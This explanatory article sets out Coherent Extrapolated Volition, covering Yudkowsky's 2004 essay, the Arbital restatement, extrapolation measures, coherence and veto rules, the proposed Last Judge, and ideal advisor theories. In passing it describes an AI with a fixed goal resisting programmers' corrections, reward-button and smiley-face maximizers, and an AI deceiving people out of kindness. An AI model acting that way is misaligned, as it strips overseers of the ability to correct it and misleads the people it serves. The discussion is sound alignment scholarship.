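# Coherent Extrapolated Volition, and why long-range human values are harder to extrapolate than short-term preferences

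## The question Coherent Extrapolated Volition tries to answer

Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV) is a proposal about what goal to give an artificial intelligence far more capable than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher on the risks of AI, put it forward in 2004. It belongs to AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Under CEV, the AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought better and had grown further together, and it would act where those improved wishes agree. It would not take orders or apply a moral code written by its programmers. Most of the difficulty is in extrapolating from what people say they want to what they would want under better conditions. This looks much easier for a short-term preference, such as wanting a cold drink, than for long-range values about the future of a civilization.

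### What people ask for and what they want

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) introduces the idea with two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond, guesses that it is in box A, and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. If a helper knows this and gives him box A, the helper has done what Fred asked, but most people would say that the helper has not helped him. Fred's *decision* is for box A. His *preference*, which explains the decision, is for a diamond over an empty box. Yudkowsky used the word *volition* for the sense in which Fred wants box B even while asking for box A.

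Yudkowsky described what went wrong in four ways: Fred would have been happier on opening box B; he will predictably regret not choosing it; he wanted "the box containing the diamond" and only guessed that this was box A; and he would have picked box B if he had known where the diamond was. These descriptions agree in Fred's case, but they can conflict in others. A widow may be happier never learning of her husband's debts, even though, if she knew of them, she would want to have been told. A helper guided by informed choice would therefore tell her, while one guided by happiness would keep quiet. CEV relies mainly on informed choice.

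A helper who knows Fred's volition must also decide how to act on it. The helper could advise him, open both boxes, hand him box B, quietly move the diamond, destroy box A, or let him make his mistake so that he chooses more carefully next time. Fred's wish for a diamond doesn't determine which of these is right, but his other wishes might, such as a wish to make his own choices.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the proposal, uses a more domestic example. Someone asks a friend to fetch orange juice from the refrigerator. The friend finds none and brings lemonade instead. The person still prefers orange juice, but the request rested on a false belief about what was in the refrigerator. The friend has to rely on a model of the person's tastes, because no fact about the refrigerator's contents settles the choice the way the diamond settles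 the choice of box. The person might have preferred water, for example. In another version, the refrigerator does contain orange juice, but it is poisoned and the person doesn't know. The friend could fulfill the request literally, but that would plainly go against the person's volition.

Broadly, a person's volition is what they want in the sense that survives correcting their mistakes, and their extrapolated volition is what they would want if certain features of their mind were better. These improvements are called an *idealization*, whether the person makes them in thought or an AI makes them in a model of the person. Adding one fact about a refrigerator is about the smallest possible idealization. The idealizations described on Arbital also include more time to weigh arguments, and better self-knowledge with somewhat more self-control.

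A *terminal* value is something a person wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental* value is something they want as a means to something else. In the story, the diamond is a terminal value for Fred and box A is an instrumental one. Mistakes about means are comparatively easy to correct, because a fact can show that the means will fail. If people can also be mistaken about ends, correcting those mistakes requires a further standard. CEV's proposed standard is what the same people would want after better thinking.

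### Literal wishes and fixed lists

Taking a friend's request literally usually causes only minor inconvenience, but Yudkowsky was thinking of a machine with the power to rearrange the world. He compared it to a genie that is best left in its bottle unless it attends to volition as well as to decisions. He described such a machine's goal as a *utility function*, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, so that the machine prefers outcomes with higher numbers. He suggested that an AI trained to make humans smile might end up with a utility function that tiny smiley faces satisfy just as well, and cover the solar system with them. An AI built around a reward button might fill the same space with ever larger records of its total reward.

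These thought experiments are about the goal an AI acquires in training, not its ability to understand English. An AI could understand what its trainers meant by a smile and still pursue something else.

The obvious remedy is to write down what matters. Yudkowsky mocked this as the plan of the "Four Great Moral Principles", whose inventors never ask what happens if they got the principles wrong. His argument has a simple mathematical form. Suppose that everything a person cares about adds up like this:

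U(x) = U₁(x) + U₂(x) + … + U₂₄₅(x)

Here x is an outcome and each term stands for one human drive. The number 245 is only for illustration, and Yudkowsky noted that human psychology does not really run on utility functions. Now suppose that the programmers write ten commandments, and that these work well enough to give the AI rough copies, V₁ to V₁₀, of the first ten drives. The gap between what people care about and what the AI pursues is then

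(U₁ − V₁) + … + (U₁₀ − V₁₀) + U₁₁ + … + U₂₄₅

More careful wording can shrink the bracketed terms, but it does not supply the other 235, which are missing. An AI with such a goal might protect people from harm by taking away their liberty, because liberty was not on the list.

The programmers could hope to add liberty afterwards, but a machine that maximizes a constant utility function has a reason to stop them, because a version of itself with a different function would do worse by the present one. The original function therefore stays in place, including any mistakes in it. Arbital gives the example of the ancient Greeks, who might have told a superintelligence to arrange glorious deaths in battle. Someone who would rather program in "liberal democratic values" faces a milder form of the same problem. A little more discussion might lead them to adjust the definition, but by then they could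 be stuck with the old one for a million years.

Having the AI forecast what people will believe a thousand years from now and adopt that would not be enough. The AI's own actions would influence the answer, and, as Arbital points out, people left to themselves might by then have accidentally blissed themselves out while trying to modify their own brains. A standard for separating improvements from other changes of mind has to specify which kinds of change count, such as those that come from learning a fact or hearing a better argument.

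Muehlhauser and Helm surveyed the psychology of motivation, moral psychology and neuroeconomics, and concluded that human values are complex and difficult to specify. They recommended theories of idealized preference as a starting point for machine ethics. Their conclusion supports the premise that any short list of ends will leave out a great deal, but it is weaker evidence against a short list of limits on how an AI may behave. *Position* (2026), which urges aligning AI with human aspirations rather than human flaws, proposes such limits. It objects that CEV requires solving the whole extrapolation problem, and suggests instead a minimum standard, or floor, of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, arguing that almost any set of goals needs these to succeed. Under CEV, an AI would deceive people if it concluded that idealized humanity approves of some kindly deception, whereas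 the floor would prevent this. But the floor answers a somewhat different question from CEV, because it rules out some conduct without settling what a very powerful system should try to bring about.

### A short history of the proposal

Yudkowsky published his essay through the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He expected it to become outdated quickly and wrote that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005. Tarleton (2010), in a paper also titled *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, presented the idea to the field of machine ethics as a "meta-level" approach, which means building a system that discovers which goals people would, on reflection, want such machines to have, instead of programming in a particular moral theory. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom placed CEV within a wider family of approaches that he named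 indirect normativity. Pablo, in *Indirect normativity*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines this as specifying an AI's values by reference to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. Yudkowsky then restated the proposal on Arbital, a would-be successor to Wikipedia. He and others wrote for it between about 2015 and 2017, according to *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles The Arbital Sequence*. The project ended in 2017, and the team behind the discussion site LessWrong later moved its pages there, according to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*. The restatement separated CEV's moral theory from its use as a target for AI. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* treats the idea as an account of what "right" means, with forerunners in John Rawls's reflective equilibrium and in theories that identify a person's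 good with the advice of an ideally informed adviser. The page on CEV as a target for AI moves it from a first project to a second one. On this later view, the first very capable AI should be a Task AGI, a generally capable system that carries out limited tasks people set and has no open-ended mission of its own. *Positive Alignment* (2026) counts CEV as a precursor of its own programme for AI that supports human flourishing, but does not assume that flourishing can be extrapolated to a single coherent endpoint.

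### Horizon and distance

Fetching a drink and planning a civilization differ in both *horizon* and *distance*, which are easy to confuse. A wish's horizon is how far in the future its outcomes lie. Distance, Yudkowsky's term, applies to extrapolated wishes and describes how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as they are now, and how firm the steps leading to it were. The person's actual decision has a distance of zero. At short distance, the person would readily agree once they heard the explanation. At medium distance, they would need extended education and argument, after which the wish would seem obvious in retrospect. At long distance, they would find it "not outrageous or annoying, but blankly incomprehensible".

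Horizon is measured in years, while distance is how much the self that someone consults has changed. A horizon can be short or long and a distance small or large, and all four combinations occur in ordinary life.

| | Small change to the self consulted | Large change to the self consulted |
|---|---|---|
| **Near outcome** | Someone who asked for orange juice hears that there is none and takes lemonade. | Someone wants revenge tonight, and would give it up after long talks about what revenge does to a society. |
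| **Far outcome** | A grandparent saving for a newborn's education learns that the fees are eating the money and switches accounts. | A fifteen-year-old tries to settle how she will want to live at seventy. |

In one of Yudkowsky's harsher examples of the same contrasts, Fred has decided to kill a man called Steve and explains that Steve hurts people and needs to be stopped. In fact, Fred hates Steve, and his explanation is a rationalization. Fred also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and he hopes one day to hate nobody. If his hatred were reduced, he would be horrified at his earlier self. Yudkowsky therefore left the killing out of Fred's volition, but he called this a medium-distance judgment. Although the killing would happen soon, no single fact about the world, like the one that corrected Fred about the boxes, would have changed his mind.

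Yudkowsky also imagined Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence. Fred does not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he would certainly not want anyone to build a machine that turned the solar system into paperclips. To say what the code of a well-designed AI should look like, he would need years of education, new skills and answers to moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. He would probably write different AIs depending on how that education went, and today's Fred might not recognize any of the men he could become. Both questions concern the same far future, but choosing a good outcome requires much more extrapolation than the little needed to rule out one terrible outcome.

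In everyday life, people mostly keep to the left-hand column of the table. Yudkowsky thought they should, because human guesses about what others would want are unreliable and the temptation to run other people's lives for their own good is strong. If Fred has heard a friend's argument and still disagrees, the friend should accept his decision. Yudkowsky exempted CEV from this rule, arguing that an AI is not a human helper and calls for different precautions, but those precautions still have to be worked out.

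A wish about the next thousand years is harder to extrapolate than a request about this afternoon, but the two differ in both horizon and distance, and it matters which causes most of the difficulty. If it is mainly the horizon, because the world grows less predictable and small errors have more time to add up, then giving AI systems only short tasks should remove most of the difficulty. It might then be enough for them to learn the subgoals a person is pursuing now, which researchers call narrow value learning. If it is mainly the distance, short tasks help only when the person would readily recognize the wish behind them, which may not be true even of a request about this afternoon, such as Fred asking for help with Steve.

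## How the proposal works, step by step

An AI can act on people's improved wishes only if it has a procedure for finding out what they are. Yudkowsky (2004) announced his proposal that June in *Update to Friendly AI theory*, under its original title, "Collective Volition". He presented it as an account of the "what-it-does" of a Friendly AI, his name for a superintelligence that is safe and good for humanity, and left the engineering aside. The essay therefore describes the question the AI should answer in much more detail than how the AI would answer it.

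Yudkowsky called the procedure a *dynamic*. It takes in knowledge about Fred's brain and the world, and produces an account of what Fred would want. He warned that calling a process a dynamic doesn't guarantee that it finds Fred's volition, since someone could give that name to a process that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and reads his wishes from how the leaves wave. Whether a dynamic succeeds depends on how it models Fred and what it changes in the model.

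### A model of each mind

The AI begins with the people alive today. Yudkowsky had in mind a model of each individual mind, as detailed as the task required, rather than a projection of trends in the wishes of past and present humans. He defined what the model should predict with an imaginary experiment in which someone adds new knowledge to a person's mind, has them think for a year, or sees what they believe after growing up for another fifty years. The AI would estimate the result without carrying out the experiment, as an engineer estimates the load at which a bridge would collapse. On this definition, what a person would want is a question of fact, and the AI can be more or less certain about it.

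Readers often asked whether a sufficiently accurate model of a person would itself be a person. Yudkowsky replied that people imagine one another all the time without creating anyone, and that perfect prediction is impossible anyway. The AI would predict only general features of the outcome. For example, it might be 99% confident that a perfect extrapolation would show between 78% and 82% of humanity agreeing on some proposition, even if it could not say which individuals would agree. Opinion polls work in a similar way. In both cases, errors that differ from person to person tend to cancel out over many people, but an error that skews every result in the same direction does not. Yudkowsky thought such an error could arise if the AI is not allowed to build conscious models, because its predictions could then be biased on certain moral questions, including which models are conscious. He had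 no solution to this in 2004.

### Four changes to Fred's mind

Yudkowsky then listed four improvements for the AI to make to the model. Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, although he explains the wish as concern for Steve's victims. Each improvement affects that wish differently.

The first improvement is to imagine that Fred "knew more". If he learned that Steve had never hurt anybody, he would lose his stated reason for killing him, but he would still hate Steve and might soon find another reason. New facts do most to change a wish that depends on a false belief, like the wish for box A. Even then, a person may resist them. Yudkowsky imagined a Fred who refuses to consider that box A might be empty or to discuss what should happen if it is, and is still indignant when he opens it and finds nothing.

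Yudkowsky explained "thought faster" with the example of someone who plans to reach a banana using an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week of thought, they would see and prefer a simple method that needs three ropes and a teddy bear. He used the phrase to mean thinking better as well as faster, for instance with more neurons or computing power. The effect on Fred is hard to guess, because he might think about methods and only come up with a neater plan for the murder, or think about his own moral beliefs and notice that they forbid it.

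Fred changes his mind by becoming more the person he wishes he were. He hopes to hate nobody, and he pictures this as growing into a "celestial being of pure energy", a myth of his home islands. The AI predicts that he will stop believing in such beings, but that his wish to be free of hatred will deepen over the years anyway. That wish matters as much as the fact that he would reject killing Steve if he hated him less. It has to come from Fred, because otherwise an AI could overrule almost anything he wanted by altering him until he disagreed. Yudkowsky used the word "humane" for what human beings, being human, wish they were.

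Finally, the AI should model what Fred would want if he and everyone else "had grown up farther together". This means including people's influence on one another, rather than modeling the person Fred would become if he made all his decisions alone in a padded cell. Leaving that influence out would make the prediction less accurate. Yudkowsky also thought that some social forces make people kinder; for example, Fred might have to explain himself to Steve's friends. Other social forces may deserve to be left out, such as those that lead people to the most appealing trash-talk television.

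Yudkowsky also lets the person decide which influences and desires count. Before determining what Fred wants, the AI determines whether he wants a given desire to be part of his volition. Given his beliefs about hatred, Fred would presumably want his hatred of Steve left out.

This looks circular, because the answer may depend on which version of Fred the AI consults. Yudkowsky's solution was to extrapolate in steps, starting from the current self. People can first ask which definition of wisdom they would choose if they knew more and thought faster. Asking what they would choose if they were wiser would not help, because that question already relies on a definition of wisdom. The somewhat wiser self can then choose a better definition for the next step, while the AI keeps track of the growing distance from the original person. Critics reply that the choice of first steps already favors some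 outcomes over others. Yudkowsky also pointed to another circularity that he had not yet removed. The AI tries to predict what people will come to value, but its own actions will be among the main influences on those values.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Once the AI has improved the model, it needs to know how far to trust the result. Yudkowsky proposed three measures for this, which he called ad hoc and expected to replace.

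*Spread* is unpredictability. A person may predictably want a banana tomorrow, or may have a 30% chance of wanting one, depending on events that nobody can foresee or compute. For a yes-or-no question, spread is smallest when the probability of one answer is close to 0 or 1, and largest when it is one half. If the improved Fred rejects the killing in nearly every version of his future that the AI considers, the answer has little spread. Extrapolating the wish to be a better person can increase or reduce spread. Spread can grow when someone has not decided what kind of person to become, because millions of later choices may depend on that decision. But someone torn between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if they were a nicer person, which would reduce the spread.

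*Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when a person would refuse a banana if they got one and complain if they didn't. The unimproved Fred is muddled about Steve, because he wants to kill out of hatred and believes that nobody should. Arbital gives an example that is easier to state exactly. Someone prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No utility function can represent these preferences, because the numbers would have to satisfy

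U(onions) > U(pineapple) > U(mushrooms) > U(onions)

which would make the first number greater than itself. A helper can still do something useful for this person. They could offer all three toppings at once and see which one the person takes, or work out which the person would enjoy most. They could also explain circular preferences and ask what the person would like done about them. If the person's reply varies widely with the wording of the explanation, removing the muddle has created spread, and Arbital recommends falling back on one of the simpler methods.

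Fred's rejection of the killing lies at a medium *distance* from his present self. Yudkowsky added that the distance might be short if people routinely modified their own minds, because they might then regard Fred's regret after losing his hatred much as they now regard his regret after opening the wrong box. So distance depends partly on what the person is used to. Even a far-reaching change can be easy to explain to someone who has been through a few like it.

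### Coherence and influence

The AI next compares different people's extrapolated wishes and looks for *coherence*, which is strong agreement among many of them, with little spread or muddle and no strong opposition. Coherence increases as more people share a wish, and as they feel it more strongly or hold it with more settled conviction. Opposition reduces coherence, though muddled opposition reduces it less.

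Yudkowsky did not intend a majority vote. He wrote that a minor, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, unmuddled preference of 10%. The essay gives no formula for this, but an invented one shows how it could happen. Suppose each group's weight is its share of the population multiplied by the strength and clarity of its preference, both scored from 0 to 1. If the other 30% of humanity have no preference, the 10% would prevail when their strength multiplied by their clarity is more than six times that of the 60%.

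| Group | Share | Strength | Clarity | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, muddled supporters of a plan | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| Strong, clear opponents | 0.10 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.09 |

The opponents win, 0.09 to 0.06, although there are six times as many supporters. If the supporters' wish were just as mild but not muddled, their weight would rise to 0.12 and they would win. The result therefore depends on how the AI measures strength and clarity, and the essay gives no way to compare the strength of different people's wishes.

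The AI would need more than a bare lead to carry out the plan. Yudkowsky used the word *influence* for whatever the AI does to serve coherent wishes, and he wanted a positive instruction to need more agreement than a veto. The AI should be "conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen carefully for 'no.'" Suppose it acts only if the weight in favor exceeds the weight against by at least 0.3. If the two groups swapped sides, so that the determined 10% wanted the plan and the mild 60% opposed it, the minority would be ahead by only 0.03. The AI would not act, so with these numbers the minority can stop a plan but cannot impose one.

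The asymmetry exists because a mistake in steering humanity into one narrow set of outcomes would be much worse than a mistake in preventing one. Steering rules out almost every other future, while preventing a narrow set of outcomes, such as a solar system full of paperclips, leaves almost everything else possible.

Distance should also weaken instructions to do something faster than warnings against doing something. Yudkowsky gave the example of an 80% probability that people's unimaginably distant future selves would attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand. This would be a poor reason to encourage people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to prevent anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the future selves are five steps away, and each step reduces the force of an instruction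 by half but the force of a warning by only a tenth. The instruction to promote cheesecake then has a force of 0.8 × 0.5⁵, or about 0.03, and the warning against destroying it has a force of 0.8 × 0.9⁵, or about 0.47.

Under the same rules, stopping Fred from committing the murder is a veto, which Steve and nearly everybody else would presumably support. Removing Fred's hatred would actively alter one man's mind, so it would need much firmer support. The AI discounted Fred's wish to kill because of its model of a Fred with less hatred, but it may consult that model without making the real Fred match it.

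This protection is weaker than it looks when a veto itself has large effects. Stopping a murder is clearly a veto. But the essay also suggests that later generations might regard compulsory schooling as a crime. If distant future selves objected to schools, stopping people from sending children to them would transform every society on Earth. The AI's caution would depend on how it distinguishes preventing something from bringing something about, and the essay bases that distinction on how narrow the outcomes are.

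### A first procedure that can replace itself

These steps describe only the *initial dynamic*, the first extrapolation procedure that the programmers write. Yudkowsky did not expect them to get it exactly right. He wanted it to be good enough to work out what humanity would prefer in its place, and then to replace itself with that. The replacement could be a better way of extrapolating volition, a legislature, a constitution, or no AI at all. He compared this to an AI that is just clever enough to improve its own code. The programmers still have to write something that works, because an AI cannot ask humanity what it wants until someone has defined what asking means.

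In *Re*, a message to a mailing list whose members were discussing the essay, Yudkowsky (2004) wrote that the AI should treat its own decisions as an approximation of what extrapolated humankind would *decide*. A separate AI that consulted humanity's volition as a set of data, with the fixed goal of satisfying human wishes, might change people so that their wishes became easy to satisfy. Deciding is also broader than wanting, since people decide on methods too, such as whether to look for the best possible outcome or settle for a good one. A decision can also be about the AI's own code, which is how the initial dynamic comes to rewrite itself.

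Within two days of writing the main text, Yudkowsky called it obsolete. He had realized that he was confusing CEV as an initial dynamic, meant to find out what humanity wants, with CEV as what he called a "Nice Place to Live", a lasting arrangement under which people might enjoy living. For the second purpose, he had suggested that the AI leave the details of individual lives alone and change only a few background conditions of the world (ageing is one such condition today). The new conditions should be few enough for people to learn them all and predictable enough to plan around.

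Yudkowsky concluded that features of this kind did not belong in the initial dynamic. They were guesses, they complicated the program, they would matter only if humanity chose to live that way, and they might be hard to remove later. He put the rules about coherence and influence in the same category. If the initial dynamic required near-unanimous agreement for every large change, humanity might never move far from the programmers' first attempt. Compromise is especially hard to get rid of, because people would have to compromise on how to get rid of it. He therefore thought that a sufficiently strong majority might need to be able to rewrite the initial dynamic completely, and he allowed the influence rules to stay only if they did not interfere with this.

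The change makes extra agreement optional for choosing the successor procedure, which is the most consequential positive instruction the AI could ever carry out. The AI could then need extra agreement for a minor action but not for replacing the procedure itself. However, if extra agreement were compulsory for that choice, mistakes in the programmers' first version could become almost permanent, which the proposal was meant to prevent. Yudkowsky left the obsolete passages in the published essay to show that he was still working on these questions. He called this way of describing the procedure obsolete, but the later Arbital version keeps the basic aim of acting on what people's improved wishes have in common.

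### When there is no clear answer

People's extrapolated wishes will often conflict or depend on choices nobody has made yet. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to leave those options open and wait for humanity to decide. He later explained that "coherent" means the AI should act only on the coherent parts of people's extrapolated volition, not that anyone's volition is sure to be coherent. He added that where a person's development could settle in several different places, the AI should keep acceptable routes open and not choose among them itself. In Arbital's example, people may agree that they don't want to be turned into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should then prevent people from being turned into paperclips and not intervene in the choice of toppings.

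If spread and muddle are too great for the AI to extrapolate anything important, it should not guess. A young Friendly AI would leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way. Yudkowsky insisted that such a failure be visible and safe. The AI must be able to conclude that humanity does not want anything in this sense, because an AI forced to produce a result will produce one even when there is nothing to find.

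The programmers could then try another definition of what it means to want something, within limits. Yudkowsky was willing to accept a rule under which the AI extrapolates until people's medium-distance wishes agree with one another and do not conflict with long-distance vetoes. If that fails, it tries the steps in a different order, and if that fails too, it stops. With many definitions to try, the programmers could keep going until one gave the answer they liked. A free choice among *n* results gives them log₂ *n* bits of influence over the future. Yudkowsky would allow about three attempts, or 1.6 bits, and thought that anyone looking through sixteen (4 bits) should rethink the whole strategy. Arbital also argues for stopping early, because after a dozen attempts the definition that finally passed would probably be the first one whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

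Yudkowsky guessed that people would want the AI to *satisfice*, which means choosing a future that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. He imagined "emergency first aid" for civilization, which would give people time to grow up without doing humanity's work for it. Once people knew enough and were wise enough that their decisions rarely conflicted with their volitions, they could decide matters by voting directly. First aid needs a much less detailed extrapolation than designing an ideal civilization, because many different futures would satisfy the wish not to die in a catastrophe. He also expected people's wishes to agree most about first aid. An AI that did only this would need comparatively little from its model of Fred. The initial dynamic does not guarantee that limit, though, since humanity's extrapolated volition could favor something more ambitious.

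### Checking the answer before acting on it

The procedure might work as the programmers designed it and still lead to something terrible. As a precaution, Yudkowsky considered appointing a *Last Judge*, somebody known for their tolerance and broad-mindedness, who would look at the predicted outcome before the AI acted and return only a 1 to go ahead or a 0 to stop. He was not sure one would be needed. He thought a better theory of Friendly AI should settle that question, along with which other tests the AI had to pass first.

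The judge can answer only yes or no, because anyone who can ask for changes can take over the future a little at a time. In Yudkowsky's words, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." The programmers may refuse to run an AI whose plans they object to, since that would leave humanity no worse off than before, but they may not adjust the plans until they like them.

Even a yes-or-no decision is hard to make well, because a good future might look horrifying. Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine an American of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Some people in 1800 would be appalled that the federal government had forced every state to abolish slavery. Abolitionists might welcome this, but most would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might begin to doubt abolition if it led to this. He expected people today to find something equally shocking in any future that had improved as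 much.

Arbital describes the same dilemma with the ancient Greeks. Suppose they wisely build a superintelligence that follows their extrapolated volition rather than their current ideal of glorious death in battle. They look at what it is going to do and are horrified to find that hardly anybody in the future dies that way. If they override it, they lose the benefit of the procedure. Now suppose they avoid the temptation by refusing to look, but their program has a fault that nobody noticed, and the AI turns their world into paperclips. Looking at the output makes it possible to catch such faults, but it also tempts people to replace humanity's improved judgment with their own present judgment.

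Arbital suggests a way to keep the check while reducing the temptation. One volunteer looks at the output and answers 1 or 0, and the programmers learn nothing else if the answer is 0. To make sure of this, the volunteer might sit in a room with explosives that go off if they answer 0. Even looking could be dangerous, because a detailed picture of a strange future might manipulate the viewer's mind.

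A check like this is most useful for catching gross failures. A Greek judge no wiser than other Greeks could reject a world of paperclips, but would need to be much wiser to tell whether a future without heroic deaths was moral progress or a disaster. The judge is therefore least reliable when extrapolated values are far from present ones, which is where CEV is supposed to improve most on present judgment.

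One response is to extrapolate the judge as well. In Cederborg's *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, an argument against relying on such a switch, the person holding it is an improved version of some real human being. Cederborg points out that the switch could simply malfunction, or that reckless people could remove it. A careful team might also disable it after it had stopped the AI several times, if they took this for a fault and feared that a rival was about to launch something worse. The more difficult case is one in which the switch works. The chance that a bad plan gets through is

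P(the plan is bad) × P(the judge approves, given that the plan is bad)

and an independent judge keeps the second factor small. But if the programmers have misunderstood what a human mind is, the same misunderstanding may affect both the extrapolation behind the plan and the extrapolation of the judge. In Cederborg's example, the result of extrapolating the judge is a mind that realizes that it does not really derive from a human being. It sees what is wrong with the plan, but it feels that it has no right to interfere with something that humans have started, and so it approves. Cederborg does not conclude that the switch is useless, and compares it to a seatbelt, which becomes dangerous if the driver believes that it protects against everything. An ordinary human judge would avoid the shared mistake in the extrapolation, but would bring back the problem of the visitor from 1800.

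Goertzel (2005), in *Iterated Collective Volition Extrapolation*, objected that a judge's yes or no is too crude. Suppose that minds tend to reach one of a few stable states as they grow wiser, and that surroundings heavily influence which one a person reaches. The judge could accept the state that most people would reach on average, or could call off the whole project, and neither seemed right to Goertzel. He considered dividing the universe among the states in proportion to their probability, but noted that perhaps none of the resulting minds would want this.

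Goertzel's alternative to the Last Judge lets everyone check the result. Humanity builds a machine that extrapolates its volition, studies the result, and then builds another machine to extrapolate the volition of the people who have studied it. This continues until several results in a row roughly agree. Goertzel offered the idea mainly for amusement, but it has an advantage over the Last Judge, because people take part in the decision and can learn from each round. Agreement between rounds would be weaker evidence than it appears, though. People might come to believe the first prediction because they had read it, and later results would then match it even if it was wrong. Yudkowsky had a similar worry that an AI which displayed its reasoning about humanity's volition would harm people, who ought to invent their own philosophies instead of looking up the answers.

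### The three directions in the Arbital version

Yudkowsky later described the improvements in plainer terms on Arbital. He listed three directions for extrapolating an individual's volition: more knowledge, more consideration of arguments, and more *reflectivity*, meaning greater self-knowledge and, to some degree, greater self-control. A superintelligence would go very far in each direction, asking what people would want if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast as it does and consider all the arguments, and knew themselves perfectly.

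More knowledge corresponds to the first change in the 2004 essay, and considering more arguments replaces the looser idea of thinking faster. The new wording emphasizes judging whether an argument is valid, not just having more time or more neurons. Fred would not make much progress in this direction if he only worked out a neater plan for killing Steve. Reflectivity covers much of what the essay called being "more the people we wished we were". Arbital's example is someone who campaigns to outlaw green shoes and believes they do it out of the goodness of their heart. If they could see a printout of their own emotions, they would find a good deal of bitterness toward people who wear green shoes, and they would change their mind.

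The core directions no longer include growing up farther together. In the 2004 version, the improved Fred developed partly through his dealings with other people, whereas the three directions describe changes that one mind could undergo alone. The AI still looks for what most people's extrapolated wishes have in common, but it can extrapolate each person separately first. The order matters if people's values depend on who they form them with, because two people who would have agreed after arguing with each other might still disagree if each only considered arguments alone.

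A printout of Fred's emotions would show that he hates Steve, but not whether he should give up the hatred. With perfect self-knowledge, Fred might conclude that the hatred was the most honest thing about him, and that his belief in never killing out of hatred was a habit he had picked up from his neighbors. Greater self-control would not settle the matter, because he could use it to suppress either the hatred or the belief. Arbital acknowledges that greater self-control raises the question of which parts of a person should control which others, but does not answer it.

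## Choosing which improved self to consult

Even with perfect self-knowledge, Fred would still have to decide whether his hatred or his belief about killing should give way. Moral philosophers faced this kind of question long before anyone proposed having a machine answer it. Many of them define a person's good as what an improved version of that person would want. For decades they have argued about which improvements to include and why the improved version should have any authority.

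### The ideal advisor family

The simplest theory of this kind is that a person's life goes well when they get what they want. *Subjectivists* hold that people's desires make things good for them. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), which considers whether AI systems could have lives that go well or badly, supports this idea with the "resonance requirement" of the American philosopher Peter Railton, which says that what is good for someone must connect with what they value. A list of goods that ignored people's desires might include something a person didn't care about at all.

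People often want things by mistake, however. Muehlhauser, who had recommended ideal preference theories for machine ethics, and a co-author, Williamson, who posted as crazy88, gave the example of someone who reaches for a glass of bleach, thinking it is water. A fully informed version of this person would not want the bleach. But fully informed people don't need to look anything up, so the informed version of someone going to the movies has no wish to check the showing times, although checking them would be good for the actual moviegoer. Philosophers therefore ask what the informed version would *advise* the uninformed one to want. Connie Rosati, an American philosopher, called these views ideal advisor theories. They share one form:

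x is good for A if, and because, I(A) would want A to have x

Here A is the person as they are now, I is an idealization, and I(A) is the improved person it produces. Subjectivists and people who believe in independent values disagree about the word "because". Someone who thinks friendship is good whatever anybody wants could agree that a well-informed person would want it, but would add that informed people want it because they notice its value. A subjectivist thinks friendship is good because the informed person wants it.

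Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traced the approach to John Stuart Mill, who proposed comparing the value of two experiences by asking people who had had both. Later defenders, including Richard Brandt (in a 1979 book), Railton, and the economist John Harsanyi, gave the advisor much more information. David Lewis and Bernard Williams required less information, and Williams applied the approach to a person's reasons for acting. The versions differ mainly in how they idealize the advisor.

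| Proposed by | What the idealization gives the person |
|---|---|
| Williams | Freedom from false beliefs |
| Lewis | A completely accurate imagination, but not every true fact |
| Harsanyi | All the relevant facts, great care in reasoning, and the state of mind best suited to rational choice |
| Railton | Full and vivid information about themselves and their circumstances, with no errors of reasoning |
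| Yudkowsky, on Arbital | Everything the AI knows, time to consider all the arguments, perfect self-knowledge and better self-control |

Muehlhauser and crazy88 pointed out that CEV has a different purpose from the other theories. Philosophers want to define what is good for a person, so one clear counterexample may refute their definition. In CEV, the AI uses the extrapolated person to find out what is good, and a reasonably accurate answer may be enough.

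But the AI still needs a particular I, because without one its answer can't be accurate or inaccurate. Yudkowsky made a similar point in the comments on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*. He argued that telling a chess program to make "good moves" is useless, even if someone adds that good moves are wise and well informed. Once the programmer has defined a winning position, the program can search for moves that lead to one, and can approximate the best move when it cannot calculate it. He thought ideal advisor theories were attractive for the same reason, since adding knowledge to a model of someone's decisions and running it for longer sounds like something a computer could do.

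### Comparing lives from the inside

To advise A on how to live, I(A) has to compare all the lives that A might lead. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that this makes the approach unworkable, because some lives can be judged only by living them, and living one changes how a person experiences the next. In his example, an advisor who has already experienced many kisses can no longer find out what a kiss would be like for someone who had never kissed anyone.

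The advisor might take a drug that erases the memory of each life before the next begins, then recover all the memories at the end. Sobel replied that suddenly remembering a life, after hundreds of other lives have shaped the advisor's outlook, may be very unlike living it. The process might also drive the advisor mad. Requiring a sane advisor would not help if every version of A similar enough to speak for A would go mad.

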